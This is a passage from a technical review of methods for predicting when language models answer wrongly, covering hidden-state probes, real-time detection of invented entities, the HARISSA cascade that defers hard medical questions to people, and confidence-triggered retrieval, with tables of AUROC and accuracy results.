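The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again less strongly near the end. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the prefill state was more informative than the last generated token. Someone who compared the prefill state with a badly chosen answer token could therefore wrongly conclude that writing the answer adds nothing. The signal at the exact answer is also harder to use, because the system has to find that answer in the text, which Orgad and colleagues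 did with another prompt to a language model.

These probes transferred poorly between datasets. The researchers trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the token scores of the exact answer, which need no training. Those that did were mostly trained and tested on tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

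They also looked at errors that models repeat. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of a single answer. The probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Semantic entropy misses these repeated errors, and they are hard to recognise from hidden states too.

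Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, report a similar split among false answers. One class had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of true answers, and standard detectors failed on it. Another class had hidden states that formed separate clusters, and it was easy to detect. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true.

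The hidden states do contain some information about repeated errors. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose substantially on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The method can't help if none of the samples is right, and the researchers present it as a way to study models, not as a practical remedy.

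### Flagging invented details as the model writes

A single score is of limited use for a long answer that mixes true and false details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that scores every token as the model writes it. The probe looks for false names, dates, citations and similar details, which the researchers call entities. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity occupies specific tokens and can be scored as soon as it appears.

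To label the training data, the researchers had several models write long answers on subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence, and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two categories as invented, so a true but obscure detail could be labelled as invented. A person who independently labelled 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the process caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. These mistakes limit both how well the probe can learn and how precisely anyone can measure its performance.

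The basic probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state *h*ᵢ of each token, read about 95% of the way through the layers:

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

Here σ converts a number to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest *p*ᵢ among its tokens. This allows for phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the final digits may be wrong. Early in training, the probe learns from every token's label; later, it learns mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

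A second version adds an adapter that acts on all tokens and can alter what the model writes, whereas IntroLM's adapter changes only the calculations for one special token. To limit this effect, the researchers added a training penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities. With the penalty, the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.890 on long answers, compared with 0.894 for the version in their main tests.

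The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact asks for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical prompts that were not in the training data. The researchers gave each MATH solution the score of its highest-scoring token.

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Basic probe | Probe with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
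| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The basic probe clearly beat both entropy measures on long answers. On short answers, the result depended on the model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on TriviaQA, token entropy scored 0.938 and the basic probe 0.918. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, while probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short ones.

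The MATH result looks like better transfer than Orgad and colleagues found. Training on long and varied text may partly explain this. The scoring method could also have helped, because longer solutions have more tokens that might score highly, and models often write more on problems that are hard for them.

When the probe with the adapter is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the true entities in long answers, it catches about 70% of the invented ones. In an answer with 80 true entities and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 of the invented entities, miss the other 6, and wrongly flag about 8 of the true ones. A reader could use these flags to decide what to check, but an unflagged entity might still be invented.

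A system can also stop partway through an answer, because the scores arrive during generation. Obeso and colleagues tested this with short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system halted the model and replied "I don't know". Without this check, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but cutting errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use. A system that shows text as the model writes it would also need to hold back a few words, since the probe cannot score a name until the model has produced it.

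Because the probe focuses on entities, it can miss errors in which every detail is real but the connection between them is false. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in these cases, so the probe had some examples to learn from, but it was not designed to find such errors.

A probe trained on one model could also detect invented entities in text by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of a probe on the model that wrote the text. Probes on larger models did better whichever model wrote the text. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from comparing the text with what the reading model has learned, which doesn't require access to the writing model's hidden states. A separate model could check the text, but it would have to process all of it again.

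### What hidden states add to the visible output

If another model can find errors by reading the text, the visible output may already contain most of what a probe detects. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this by building a predictor without hidden states, using the answer given, its length and format, its full wording, the prompt, and signals from generation, including token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They then added a hidden-state probe's score and measured how much the AUROC improved.

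The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model had to write the official identifier for an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer was wrong if it included an identifier that doesn't exist. The second used multiple-choice questions. The probe used the model's internal states at the answer's tokens, about 70% of the way through the layers. It averaged over the identifiers in the first task and used the answer letter in the second.

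| Model and task | Output predictor | Hidden states alone | Both together | Gain over output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but they were smallest where the probe alone scored highest. On the identifier task, a predictor that saw only Qwen's identifiers scored 0.9826, which left almost no room for improvement. This task was unusually easy for a text predictor because the same invented identifier could appear in both the training and test data.

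The case for using hidden states is stronger on multiple-choice questions, although the gain there depended on how much of the output the other predictor received. The gain was largest, at 0.0596, when that predictor received only the text of the option Llama chose. Llama usually explained its choice, and giving the predictor the full response reduced the gain to 0.0387. The gain hardly changed for Qwen, which mostly returned a single letter. Replacing Qwen's logistic regression probe with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045, which could be chance.

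*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over predictors based on the prompt. The paper attributes this to the fact that hidden states don't necessarily encode whether an answer is factually correct.

Weaker comparisons can make hidden states look more useful. The first version of a paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (October 2026), titled *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a correctness direction from only 50 example questions. The method was much like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, but it used the last token of each supplied answer. On individual answers, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. The comparison included no other output signal, and the answers came from multiple-choice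 datasets rather than from the model. The researchers later changed the title to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the first version's figures may not reflect their final view.

A probe's usefulness also depends on what the system already computes. Li and colleagues' output predictor uses repeated samples, which take a lot of computation to generate. A system that already generates them may gain little from hidden states. If a system writes only one answer, a probe can score it with little computation and no further drafts. On the multiple-choice questions, the probe alone did better than the whole output predictor for both models.

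## Checking before and after the answer in one system: HARISSA

Most of the systems described so far judge either the question or text the model has written. HARISSA, which Alkiek and colleagues published in September 2026, judges both. It is meant for organisations that run small models on their own hardware and don't want to send hard questions to a cloud provider. When no local model seems able to answer, HARISSA sends the question to a person.

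Alkiek and colleagues tested HARISSA in two settings. The "device" setting has one 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, which can answer directly or reason at length first. Direct answers include a short justification, so they average 565 tokens on medical exam questions, compared with 4,723 for long reasoning. The "server" setting has four Qwen 3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which all answer directly.

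All the questions are multiple choice. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected MedQA's 12,723 English questions from real and practice US medical licensing exams. MedMCQA is another set of medical questions. BBH contains puzzles in logic and language, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps.

### One penalty for errors, time and deferrals

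HARISSA extends the three-action cost rule to a series of attempts at the same question. Its thresholds aim to minimise

P(wrong answer delivered) + *λ*ₜ × E(latency) + *λ*ₐ × P(deferral)

where E(latency) is the average time per question, and *λ*ₜ and *λ*ₐ are the prices of a second and of a deferral. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, use a sum of the same form, with computing cost in place of latency. So do Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, whose system moves from a small model to a large one and then to a human expert. Both of these systems measure confidence only after a model has produced an answer.

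On the device, the researchers treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth 10 seconds. Always reasoning at length gets 86.2% of MedQA questions right in 81.0 seconds on average, so the penalty is 13.8 points for errors plus 8.1 for time, or 21.9 in total. Always answering directly gets 78.8% right in 9.8 seconds, for a total penalty of 22.2. With this weighting the two are almost equally good, and a system can do better than either by reasoning at length only on the questions that need it.

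### Fine-tuning the model before fitting the probes

Alkiek and colleagues fine-tune the model before probing it so that its hidden states contain more information about whether it is right, whereas most of the probes described so far read an unchanged model. They have the original model answer the training questions, and they mark each answer for correctness. They then run each prompt and its stored answer back through the model, with temporary output layers at the last prompt token and the last answer token. Training adjusts an adapter on the attention weights so that the layers at both positions predict the mark, and the two predictions count equally.

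The researchers then discard the temporary layers and collect new answers from the fine-tuned model. They fit an ordinary logistic regression probe at each position and calibrate it with isotonic regression on separate questions. Each way of answering has its own pair of probes.

Unlike IntroLM's adapter, HARISSA's acts on every token and could change the answers, but accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.7 points. Fine-tuning raised the answer probe's AUROC from 0.716 to 0.840 for direct answers to MedQA questions, but only from 0.812 to 0.818 for answers after long reasoning, and the prefill probes gained little. Without fine-tuning, the device system was 2.5 points less accurate on MedQA and slightly slower.

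### A question's path through the system

The system tries its ways of answering in order, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. It runs prefill, and the prefill probe estimates the chance of a correct answer. If the estimate is below the skip threshold, the system moves on without generating anything. It never skips the last option.
2. Otherwise, the model writes a draft answer and the answer probe scores it. If the score is below the fall-through threshold and a more expensive option remains, the system discards the draft and moves on.
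3. When the system stops at an answer, it compares the score with the deferral threshold. It then shows the answer to the user or passes the question to a person.

Jin and colleagues give an example MedQA question about a 27-year-old man who has pain on urination after unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture is negative. The options are the autoimmune disease lupus and the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis. The correct answer is the bacterium that causes chlamydia.

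Suppose the server receives this question with a skip threshold of 0.6 and a fall-through threshold of 0.5. The probabilities here are invented, but the times are averages for MedQA. The 2-billion-parameter model runs prefill in 0.04 seconds, and its probe gives 0.45, so the system skips that model. The 4-billion-parameter model's prefill probe gives 0.70, so it spends about 10 seconds writing an answer. It chooses syphilis, but the answer probe gives 0.30, so the system discards the answer. The 9-billion-parameter model passes its prefill check and answers chlamydia after another 20 seconds. This answer scores 0.90, so the system shows it to the user. If the score had been low, the system would have tried the largest model, and if that model had also scored low, it would have sent the question to a person.

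### What the answer state adds

HARISSA uses the same model, questions and type of probe before and after the answer, so the two readings can be compared more directly than usual. The table gives AUROCs on the device, averaged over direct answers and long reasoning. The text-only baseline is ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained on the wording of the questions.

| Dataset | Question text only | Prefill probe | Answer probe |
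|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| MedMCQA | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BBH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The answer probe is better on every dataset, but its lead over the prefill probe is about twice as large on MedQA as on BBH. Alkiek and colleagues attribute this to BBH questions often being visibly easy or hard. Some puzzles involve three shuffled objects and others seven, and a classifier can learn which kinds the model tends to fail. A hard MedQA question usually looks much like an easy one, with a description of a patient followed by a request for a diagnosis or treatment, and getting it right depends on knowing the relevant facts.

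The prefill probe beats the text classifier by 0.07 to 0.10 on all three datasets, so the hidden states add a similar amount each time. Most of the difference in the probe's scores between datasets comes from how much can be predicted from the questions' wording alone. Some of the probe's advantage may reflect the classifier's limits, since a larger text model with more medical knowledge might judge the questions better.

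The answer state reflects the option the model chose. It also comes after hundreds of tokens of written justification, so the model has done more computation on the problem by then.

Prefill probes can score much higher on other data. The ordinary prefill probe that Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues tested, for example, scored 0.871. Their test questions came from three collections of differing difficulty, so a classifier could raise its score just by recognising the type of question. They also had a pool of 136,515 questions, while HARISSA's MedQA probes had 10,178 for training. On MedQA, HARISSA's prefill probes score 0.604 with the smallest model and 0.745 with the largest.

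### When checking before the answer pays

On the device, the best skip threshold was 0 for all three datasets, so the system never used the prefill probe to skip a direct answer. The latencies help explain why. If the system would have rejected a direct answer to a MedQA question anyway, skipping it saves 9.8 seconds. If it would have accepted the answer, skipping it adds 71 seconds, because reasoning takes 81 seconds instead of 9.8. Skipping therefore saves time overall only if the system would have rejected nearly nine in ten of the skipped answers. The system rejects only 29% of direct answers on MedQA, and a probe with an AUROC of about 0.64 cannot pick them out that precisely.

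But long reasoning is also more accurate, so skipping the direct answer becomes worthwhile when accuracy matters enough. On MedQA, the chosen policy began to skip direct answers when the researchers valued a percentage point of accuracy at 30 seconds instead of 10.

The device results therefore come almost entirely from the answer probe:

| Dataset | Always direct | Always long reasoning | HARISSA | Questions with long reasoning |
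|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 78.8% in 9.8 s | 86.2% in 81.0 s | 85.7% in 33.0 s | 29% |
| MedMCQA | 63.6% in 7.8 s | 68.6% in 66.4 s | 68.5% in 38.4 s | 46% |
| BBH | 82.2% in 5.7 s | 90.6% in 44.9 s | 88.7% in 11.7 s | 13% |

Alkiek and colleagues summarise this as accuracy within one point of long reasoning (chain-of-thought) at 2.7 times lower latency. The 2.7 is the average of the three ratios, which range from 1.7 to 3.8. Averaging the latencies first gives 64.1 seconds for long reasoning and 27.7 seconds for HARISSA, a ratio of 2.3. On MedQA, HARISSA's total penalty is 17.6 points, against about 22 for either fixed choice.

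When the researchers removed the answer check and let the prefill probe decide alone, MedQA accuracy was 85.2% and latency rose to 55.1 seconds. A version without the skip reached 86.6% and took 39.7 seconds. It should behave the same as the full system, which never skips on the device, yet the two differ by 0.9 points and 6.7 seconds. Something other than the skip must explain this gap, such as a different training run or fall-through threshold. This suggests that small differences between versions mean little.

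On the server, a mistaken skip wastes much less time. Skipping the smallest model saves 5.8 seconds if the system would have rejected its answer. If the system would have accepted it, moving up to the 4-billion-parameter model adds only about 4 seconds. The smallest model also gets more than half of MedQA questions wrong, and the answer probe accepts some of those wrong answers. The policy skips this model on most MedQA questions, and removing the skip lowers accuracy by 6.3 points.

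The next table shows the MedQA results on the server, where the researchers treated 0.5 seconds of latency as equal to one percentage point of error. The last column converts the latency to percentage points at that rate and adds it to the error rate, so lower is better.

| System | Accuracy | Latency | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-billion model alone | 45.6% | 5.8 s | 66.0 |
| 4-billion model alone | 78.8% | 9.8 s | 40.8 |
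| 27-billion model alone | 88.4% | 29.9 s | 71.4 |
| HARISSA | 81.8% | 11.6 s | 41.4 |
| HARISSA without the skip | 75.5% | 13.3 s | 51.1 |
| HARISSA without the answer check | 77.3% | 10.1 s | 42.9 |

HARISSA does better with both checks than with either alone, but sending every question to the 4-billion-parameter model gives a slightly lower penalty on both MedQA and MedMCQA. Much of the skip's benefit on MedQA therefore comes from avoiding a poor starting model. If a percentage point of accuracy counts as much as a full second, HARISSA has the lower penalty. It then reaches 84.4% in 13.5 seconds, for a penalty of 29.1, compared with 31.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model. On BBH, HARISSA has the lower penalty even at the original weighting, 24.9 compared with 28.6.

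The researchers compared HARISSA with two earlier systems that always start with the smallest model on the server. FrugalGPT uses a separate scorer to check each answer. Self-REF, introduced in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024), fine-tunes a model to write a "confident" or "unconfident" token after its answer. On MedQA, HARISSA was 12 points more accurate than these systems at about the same latency, but the same baseline, the 4-billion-parameter model alone, would also have beaten them by about 9 points and in less time.

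### Choosing between models

A chooser that always picked a correct answer when any of the four models had one would score 95.3% on MedQA, 7 points above the largest model. Alkiek and colleagues tried to approach this score by generating an answer with every model and returning the one with the highest answer probability. This method scored 89.7%, only 1.3 points above the largest model, and took 66.0 seconds instead of 29.9. On MedMCQA it did worse than the largest model. Each probe estimates whether its own model is right, and comparing estimates from different probes did not reliably identify the better answer.

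In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) had earlier trained a classifier to make that comparison. In their system, the small model answers a multiple-choice question first, and its layers' scores for the options give an estimate of its confidence. A separate, much smaller model reads only the question and predicts how confident the large model would be. The classifier uses both estimates to predict whether the small model is wrong and the large one right. The system sent up to 42.5% fewer questions to the large model. HARISSA reads each model's own prefill state, but none of its probes is trained to predict whether moving to a larger model will help.

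### Passing questions to a person

For their main deferral results, Alkiek and colleagues set the deferral threshold equal to the fall-through threshold. The system therefore delivers any answer it accepts early, and defers only after trying its most resource-intensive option. On the device, it deferred 8.7% of MedQA questions, which cut wrong answers by 32%, from 14.3% of all questions to 9.7%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would pass 87 to a person, including 46 that the model would have answered wrong and 41 that it would have answered right. Users would still receive 97 wrong answers.

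Deferral was most precise on BBH, where the system deferred 4.2% of questions and would have answered nearly all of them wrong. On MedMCQA, it deferred 23.7% and would have answered about three fifths of those wrong. On the server, it deferred none of the MedQA or MedMCQA questions because it accepted an answer from a smaller model every time, so no question reached the last model. It answered 18.2% of all MedQA questions wrong.

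An operator can set a separate, higher deferral threshold to defer more questions, including some that the system would otherwise have answered at an early option. With 10% of questions deferred, the answer probe left fewer wrong answers than the other signals in five of the six combinations of dataset and setting. On BBH on the device, wrong answers remained on 4.9% of questions, compared with 7.6% using the probability of the generated text and 7.9% using Self-REF's confidence token. The exception was MedMCQA on the server, where the answer probe was about one point behind two signals based on token probabilities. Isotonic regression gives many answers the same score, so an operator cannot set every deferral rate exactly.

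When an early answer scores below the fall-through threshold, HARISSA tries the next option instead of deferring to a person. A MedQA question on the device may therefore go through long reasoning, which takes 81 seconds on average, before it reaches a person. Zellinger and colleagues tested letting smaller models abstain early when their confidence was very low. Across six datasets, this cut cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. It worked because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. HARISSA could defer earlier by using only the prefill probe, but on MedQA that probe would often defer questions the model could have answered.

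### How far the results extend

Alkiek and colleagues measured prefill time and generation speed on eight MedQA prompts. They then calculated all the reported latencies from these measurements and the number of tokens in each answer. They used a data-centre graphics card for both settings, so the "device" figures are for a small model on that card rather than on a phone. The largest model had 27 billion parameters and was far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

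The time saved also depends on how much longer the model takes to reason and how much reasoning improves its accuracy. With Gemma 4, long reasoning took only about 1.5 times as long as a direct answer on some tasks, and always reasoning took on average just 1.1 times as long as using HARISSA. With Cogito, an 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning improved accuracy so much that HARISSA used it on every MedQA question and saved no time.

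The probe results come from models fine-tuned to predict their own correctness, so the gap between readings taken before and after the answer may differ in other models. Ordinary training can change this gap too. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems and measured confidence from token probabilities. One version was trained on its own attempts to match a stronger model's token probabilities. Its confidence before any reasoning predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.644. For the version trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 0.320, so higher confidence went with a lower chance of success. Yet the reinforcement learning version had the most useful confidence after reasoning. Keeping only its most confident 10% of solutions before taking a majority vote raised accuracy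 from 57.4% to 62.8%. Two of the four test sets had only about 30 problems each, but the contrast was also large on a set of 500.

HARISSA can reason for longer, use a larger model or ask a person, but it cannot search for documents. It may therefore have passed questions to a person that the model could have answered with the right page in its prompt, and its results don't show how many. Researchers could test this on MedQA, because Jin and colleagues released it with 18 medical textbooks. Two physicians judged that these books contained enough evidence to answer 88% of a sample of 100 English questions.

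## Does uncertainty show when a search will help?

Searching whenever the model is unsure rests on the assumption that documents will help in those cases. Most of the evidence so far concerns *p*, the chance that the model answers correctly alone. But a search is worthwhile only when *q*, the chance that it answers correctly with documents, exceeds *p* by more than the search penalty. A model that gets a question wrong alone may still get it wrong with five passages in the prompt.

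### Dedicated systems against simple scores

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search. Eight were dedicated retrieval methods, such as SeaKR, FLARE and DRAGIN, and 27 were general-purpose uncertainty scores. The study tested them all with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a keyword search over Wikipedia, and 500 questions from each of six datasets, using ten measures of answer quality, efficiency and self-knowledge. Self-knowledge here means how well a score separates the questions the model gets right without documents from those it gets wrong, so it concerns only *p*.

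Mean entropy, one of the simple scores, is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities averaged over a draft answer. A classifier trained on questions from the same dataset uses this score to decide whether to search. If the system searches, the model answers again with the retrieved documents in its prompt. The table compares mean entropy with some of the dedicated systems on a set of simple questions and a set of questions that require combining facts.

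| Method | TriviaQA accuracy | Searches / model calls | Self-knowledge AUROC | 2WikiMultiHopQA accuracy | Searches / model calls | Self-knowledge AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 63.6% | 0 / 1.0 | – | 31.8% | 0 / 1.0 | – |
| Always searches once | 61.0% | 1.0 / 1.0 | – | 37.4% | 1.0 / 1.0 | – |
| SeaKR | 65.6% | 1.0 / 14.6 | 0.78 | 39.8% | 2.4 / 12.3 | 0.37 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 2.1 / 4.1 | 0.52 | 45.6% | 2.9 / 5.8 | 0.46 |
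| FLARE | 64.8% | 1.4 / 2.1 | 0.57 | 42.4% | 2.9 / 3.9 | 0.62 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 62.8% | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.49 | 45.4% | 2.6 / 5.2 | 0.71 |
| Mean entropy | 65.0% | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.72 | 37.8% | 0.9 / 1.9 | 0.68 |

On TriviaQA, mean entropy came within three questions of SeaKR with less than a tenth of the model calls. On Natural Questions, SeaKR scored 40.6%, below the 44.6% from never searching, while the best simple uncertainty score reached 51.2%. The dedicated systems did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they could search several times and the simple scores allowed at most one search. The call counts understate the computation that some simple scores need, because several sampled drafts evidently count as one call. Mean entropy is unaffected because it needs only one draft.

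SeaKR had the best self-knowledge on TriviaQA, yet it searched on every question. Its decisions were therefore right only for the 36% of questions the model got wrong without documents. The researchers had kept each dedicated system's original settings, so SeaKR's threshold may not have suited a newer model. DRAGIN was among the most accurate systems, although its self-knowledge was close to chance on all six datasets. Its accuracy more likely comes from searching repeatedly with good queries than from recognising what the model doesn't know.

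The simple scores also needed training questions from the dataset they would be used on. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but decisions about when to search got worse and the systems tended to search more.

*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tests whether a system can decide when to search without consulting the model. The researchers trained classifiers on 27 features in seven groups, including the Wikipedia page views of the names in a question, how often those names occur in a large text collection, and whether the question asks for a count or a comparison. Most of these features need only the question and public data. The exceptions are a group that rates the relevance of passages the system has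 already retrieved and a group that uses the model's ratings, collected in advance, of how well it knows each name.

On every dataset, at least one group of features led to accuracy as high as the uncertainty scores did. But the classifiers made the same choice for most questions in a dataset. On Natural Questions they searched for 87% to 100% of the questions and scored 49.0% to 49.8%, compared with 49.6% for always searching. On TriviaQA, the classifier that used name frequency searched for 4% of the questions and scored 63.2%, compared with 63.6% for never searching. The classifiers seem mostly to have learned whether always searching or never searching suited each dataset.

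### How often a search repairs a wrong answer

Both studies include an ideal system that is given in advance the list of questions the model will get wrong, and searches only for those. Comparing its accuracy with the accuracy of never searching and always searching shows how often a search corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right one wrong. On TriviaQA, the model alone answered 63.6% of questions correctly and the ideal system 73.6%, so searching corrected wrong answers on 10.0% of questions. Always searching gave 61.0%, so it must also have made right answers wrong on 12.6% of questions. The table gives the same calculation for all six datasets, as shares of all questions.

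| Dataset | Wrong without documents | Repaired by a search | Right without documents | Spoiled by a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.4% | 10.0% | 63.6% | 12.6% |
| Natural Questions | 55.4% | 16.2% | 44.6% | 11.2% |
| SQuAD | 82.4% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| HotpotQA | 71.4% | 17.4% | 28.6% | 5.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2% | 18.2% | 31.8% | 12.6% |
| MuSiQue | 89.4% | 5.8% | 10.6% | 6.4% |

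A single search corrected between 22% and 29% of the wrong answers on the first five datasets, and about 6% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. So even if a trigger identified every wrong answer and searched only for those, at least seven in ten of those searches would fail to correct the answer. Detecting wrong answers more accurately would not raise the share that a search corrects, but a better search engine or a model that uses the retrieved documents more accurately would.

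### Measuring retrieval benefit question by question

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, tested whether confidence predicts the benefit itself. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, wrote a short draft answer without documents, and the average log-probability of its tokens served as the confidence score. The models then answered the same questions with one passage and with five. For each question, the benefit *D* is +1 if documents turn a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if they do the opposite, and 0 if they change nothing. A system that searches on a share *s* of the questions beats a random selection of the same size by

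gain = *s* × (average *D* of the searched questions − average *D* of all questions)

A trigger therefore has to find questions that benefit more than average from a search. Finding questions the model will get wrong is useful only to the extent that the two groups overlap.

The researchers tested seven combinations of dataset, model and document collection. When the system could read an average of only half a passage per question, searching when confidence was low beat searching at random in all seven. One combination paired each TriviaQA question with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, and reading a single passage raised accuracy by 23.6 points on average. Searching for the less confident half of the questions beat searching for a random half by 7.5 points. The formula implies that the less confident half gained about 39 points from a passage.

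If the system can search for every question, choosing when to search can improve accuracy only by a limited amount. A perfect chooser is right whenever the model would be right either with or without searching. It therefore beats never searching by the share of questions where the documents turn a wrong answer into a right one, and beats always searching by the share where they turn a right answer into a wrong one. Its lead over the better of these two policies is the smaller of the two shares. In the table above, that lead is 10.0 points on TriviaQA, of which mean entropy achieved 1.4.

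With the small pools, five passages repaired 33.7% of the TriviaQA answers and spoiled only 3.7%, so always searching was a nearly perfect policy and confidence added little. With an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, searching repaired 14.7% of the same model's answers and spoiled 13.2%. The confidence trigger then beat the best fixed policy by 5.1 points when limited to an average of two passages per question. But a high ceiling doesn't guarantee a gain. On Natural Questions, with the same index and model, the ceiling was 8.4 points and the gain was 0.6, which could be chance.

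The first passage corrected some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones. Among these questions, low confidence predicted correction rather than spoiling with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROCs were only 0.44 to 0.58. Confidence was therefore somewhat useful for deciding whether to search, but hardly useful for deciding how much to read. These figures exclude questions that the model gets right or wrong either way, which a working trigger must also handle.

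The search engine's similarity scores predicted the benefit of the first Wikipedia passage about as well as confidence did, or better, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76. They become available only after the search, so they can help a system decide whether to use a passage but not whether to look for one. Getting the confidence score also takes time, because the model has to finish a draft first. For the smaller model on TriviaQA, writing the draft took 107 milliseconds, while fetching a Wikipedia passage and answering with it took 132. The system would have to skip the search on about 81% of the questions before it saved any time over always reading one passage. Dong and colleagues did not test a prefill probe, which would avoid most of this delay.

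### Stated confidence in commercial models

With many commercial models, a system cannot read the hidden states and often cannot see the token probabilities, but it can still ask the model for a confidence level. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested this in July 2026 on models listed as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, using 500 questions from each of the six datasets above. Before any search, each model wrote a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system fetched up to five passages and the model answered again. Otherwise the user received the provisional answer.

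The researchers chose the thresholds on separate questions. The best value was 0.9 for Claude and 1.0 for the other two models, so those two searched whenever their stated confidence was below 1.0. All three models were badly overconfident. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 0.875, but its answers matched the reference wording only 37.5% of the time.

Low confidence only modestly predicted that documents would improve an answer (AUROC 0.628), although this score covers all the questions with a usable confidence level, including those on which documents made no difference. Documents improved 35% of the answers. The table shows the average effect on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, across all the questions and models.

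| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always searches | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Searches on a random selection | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Searches when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Picks the better of never and always, in hindsight | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

For each model and dataset, the random selection searched on as many questions as the confidence trigger did, so the trigger's lead of 0.024 suggests that confidence helped to pick questions where a search would help. Compared with always searching, the trigger cut the number of passages by 20.4% but raised token use by 28.2%, because every question needed a provisional answer first.

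The trigger's average lead over always searching, 0.016, is less certain. After correction for multiple tests, the trigger did significantly better in only two of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Always searching did better in one, and the other 15 showed no clear difference.

Better choices about when to search cannot fully explain one of the two wins. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.5 searched on 98.8% of the questions and kept its provisional answers on only six of the 500. If all six had gone from a score of 0 to a score of 1, average F1 would have risen by 0.012, but it rose by 0.034. The rest must come from other differences between the two runs. Random variation may be one of them, because the interface did not accept the setting that makes the model's output most predictable. Sah and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the comparison with random selection, which recombines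 answers from the two fixed policies instead of repeating the two-call procedure.

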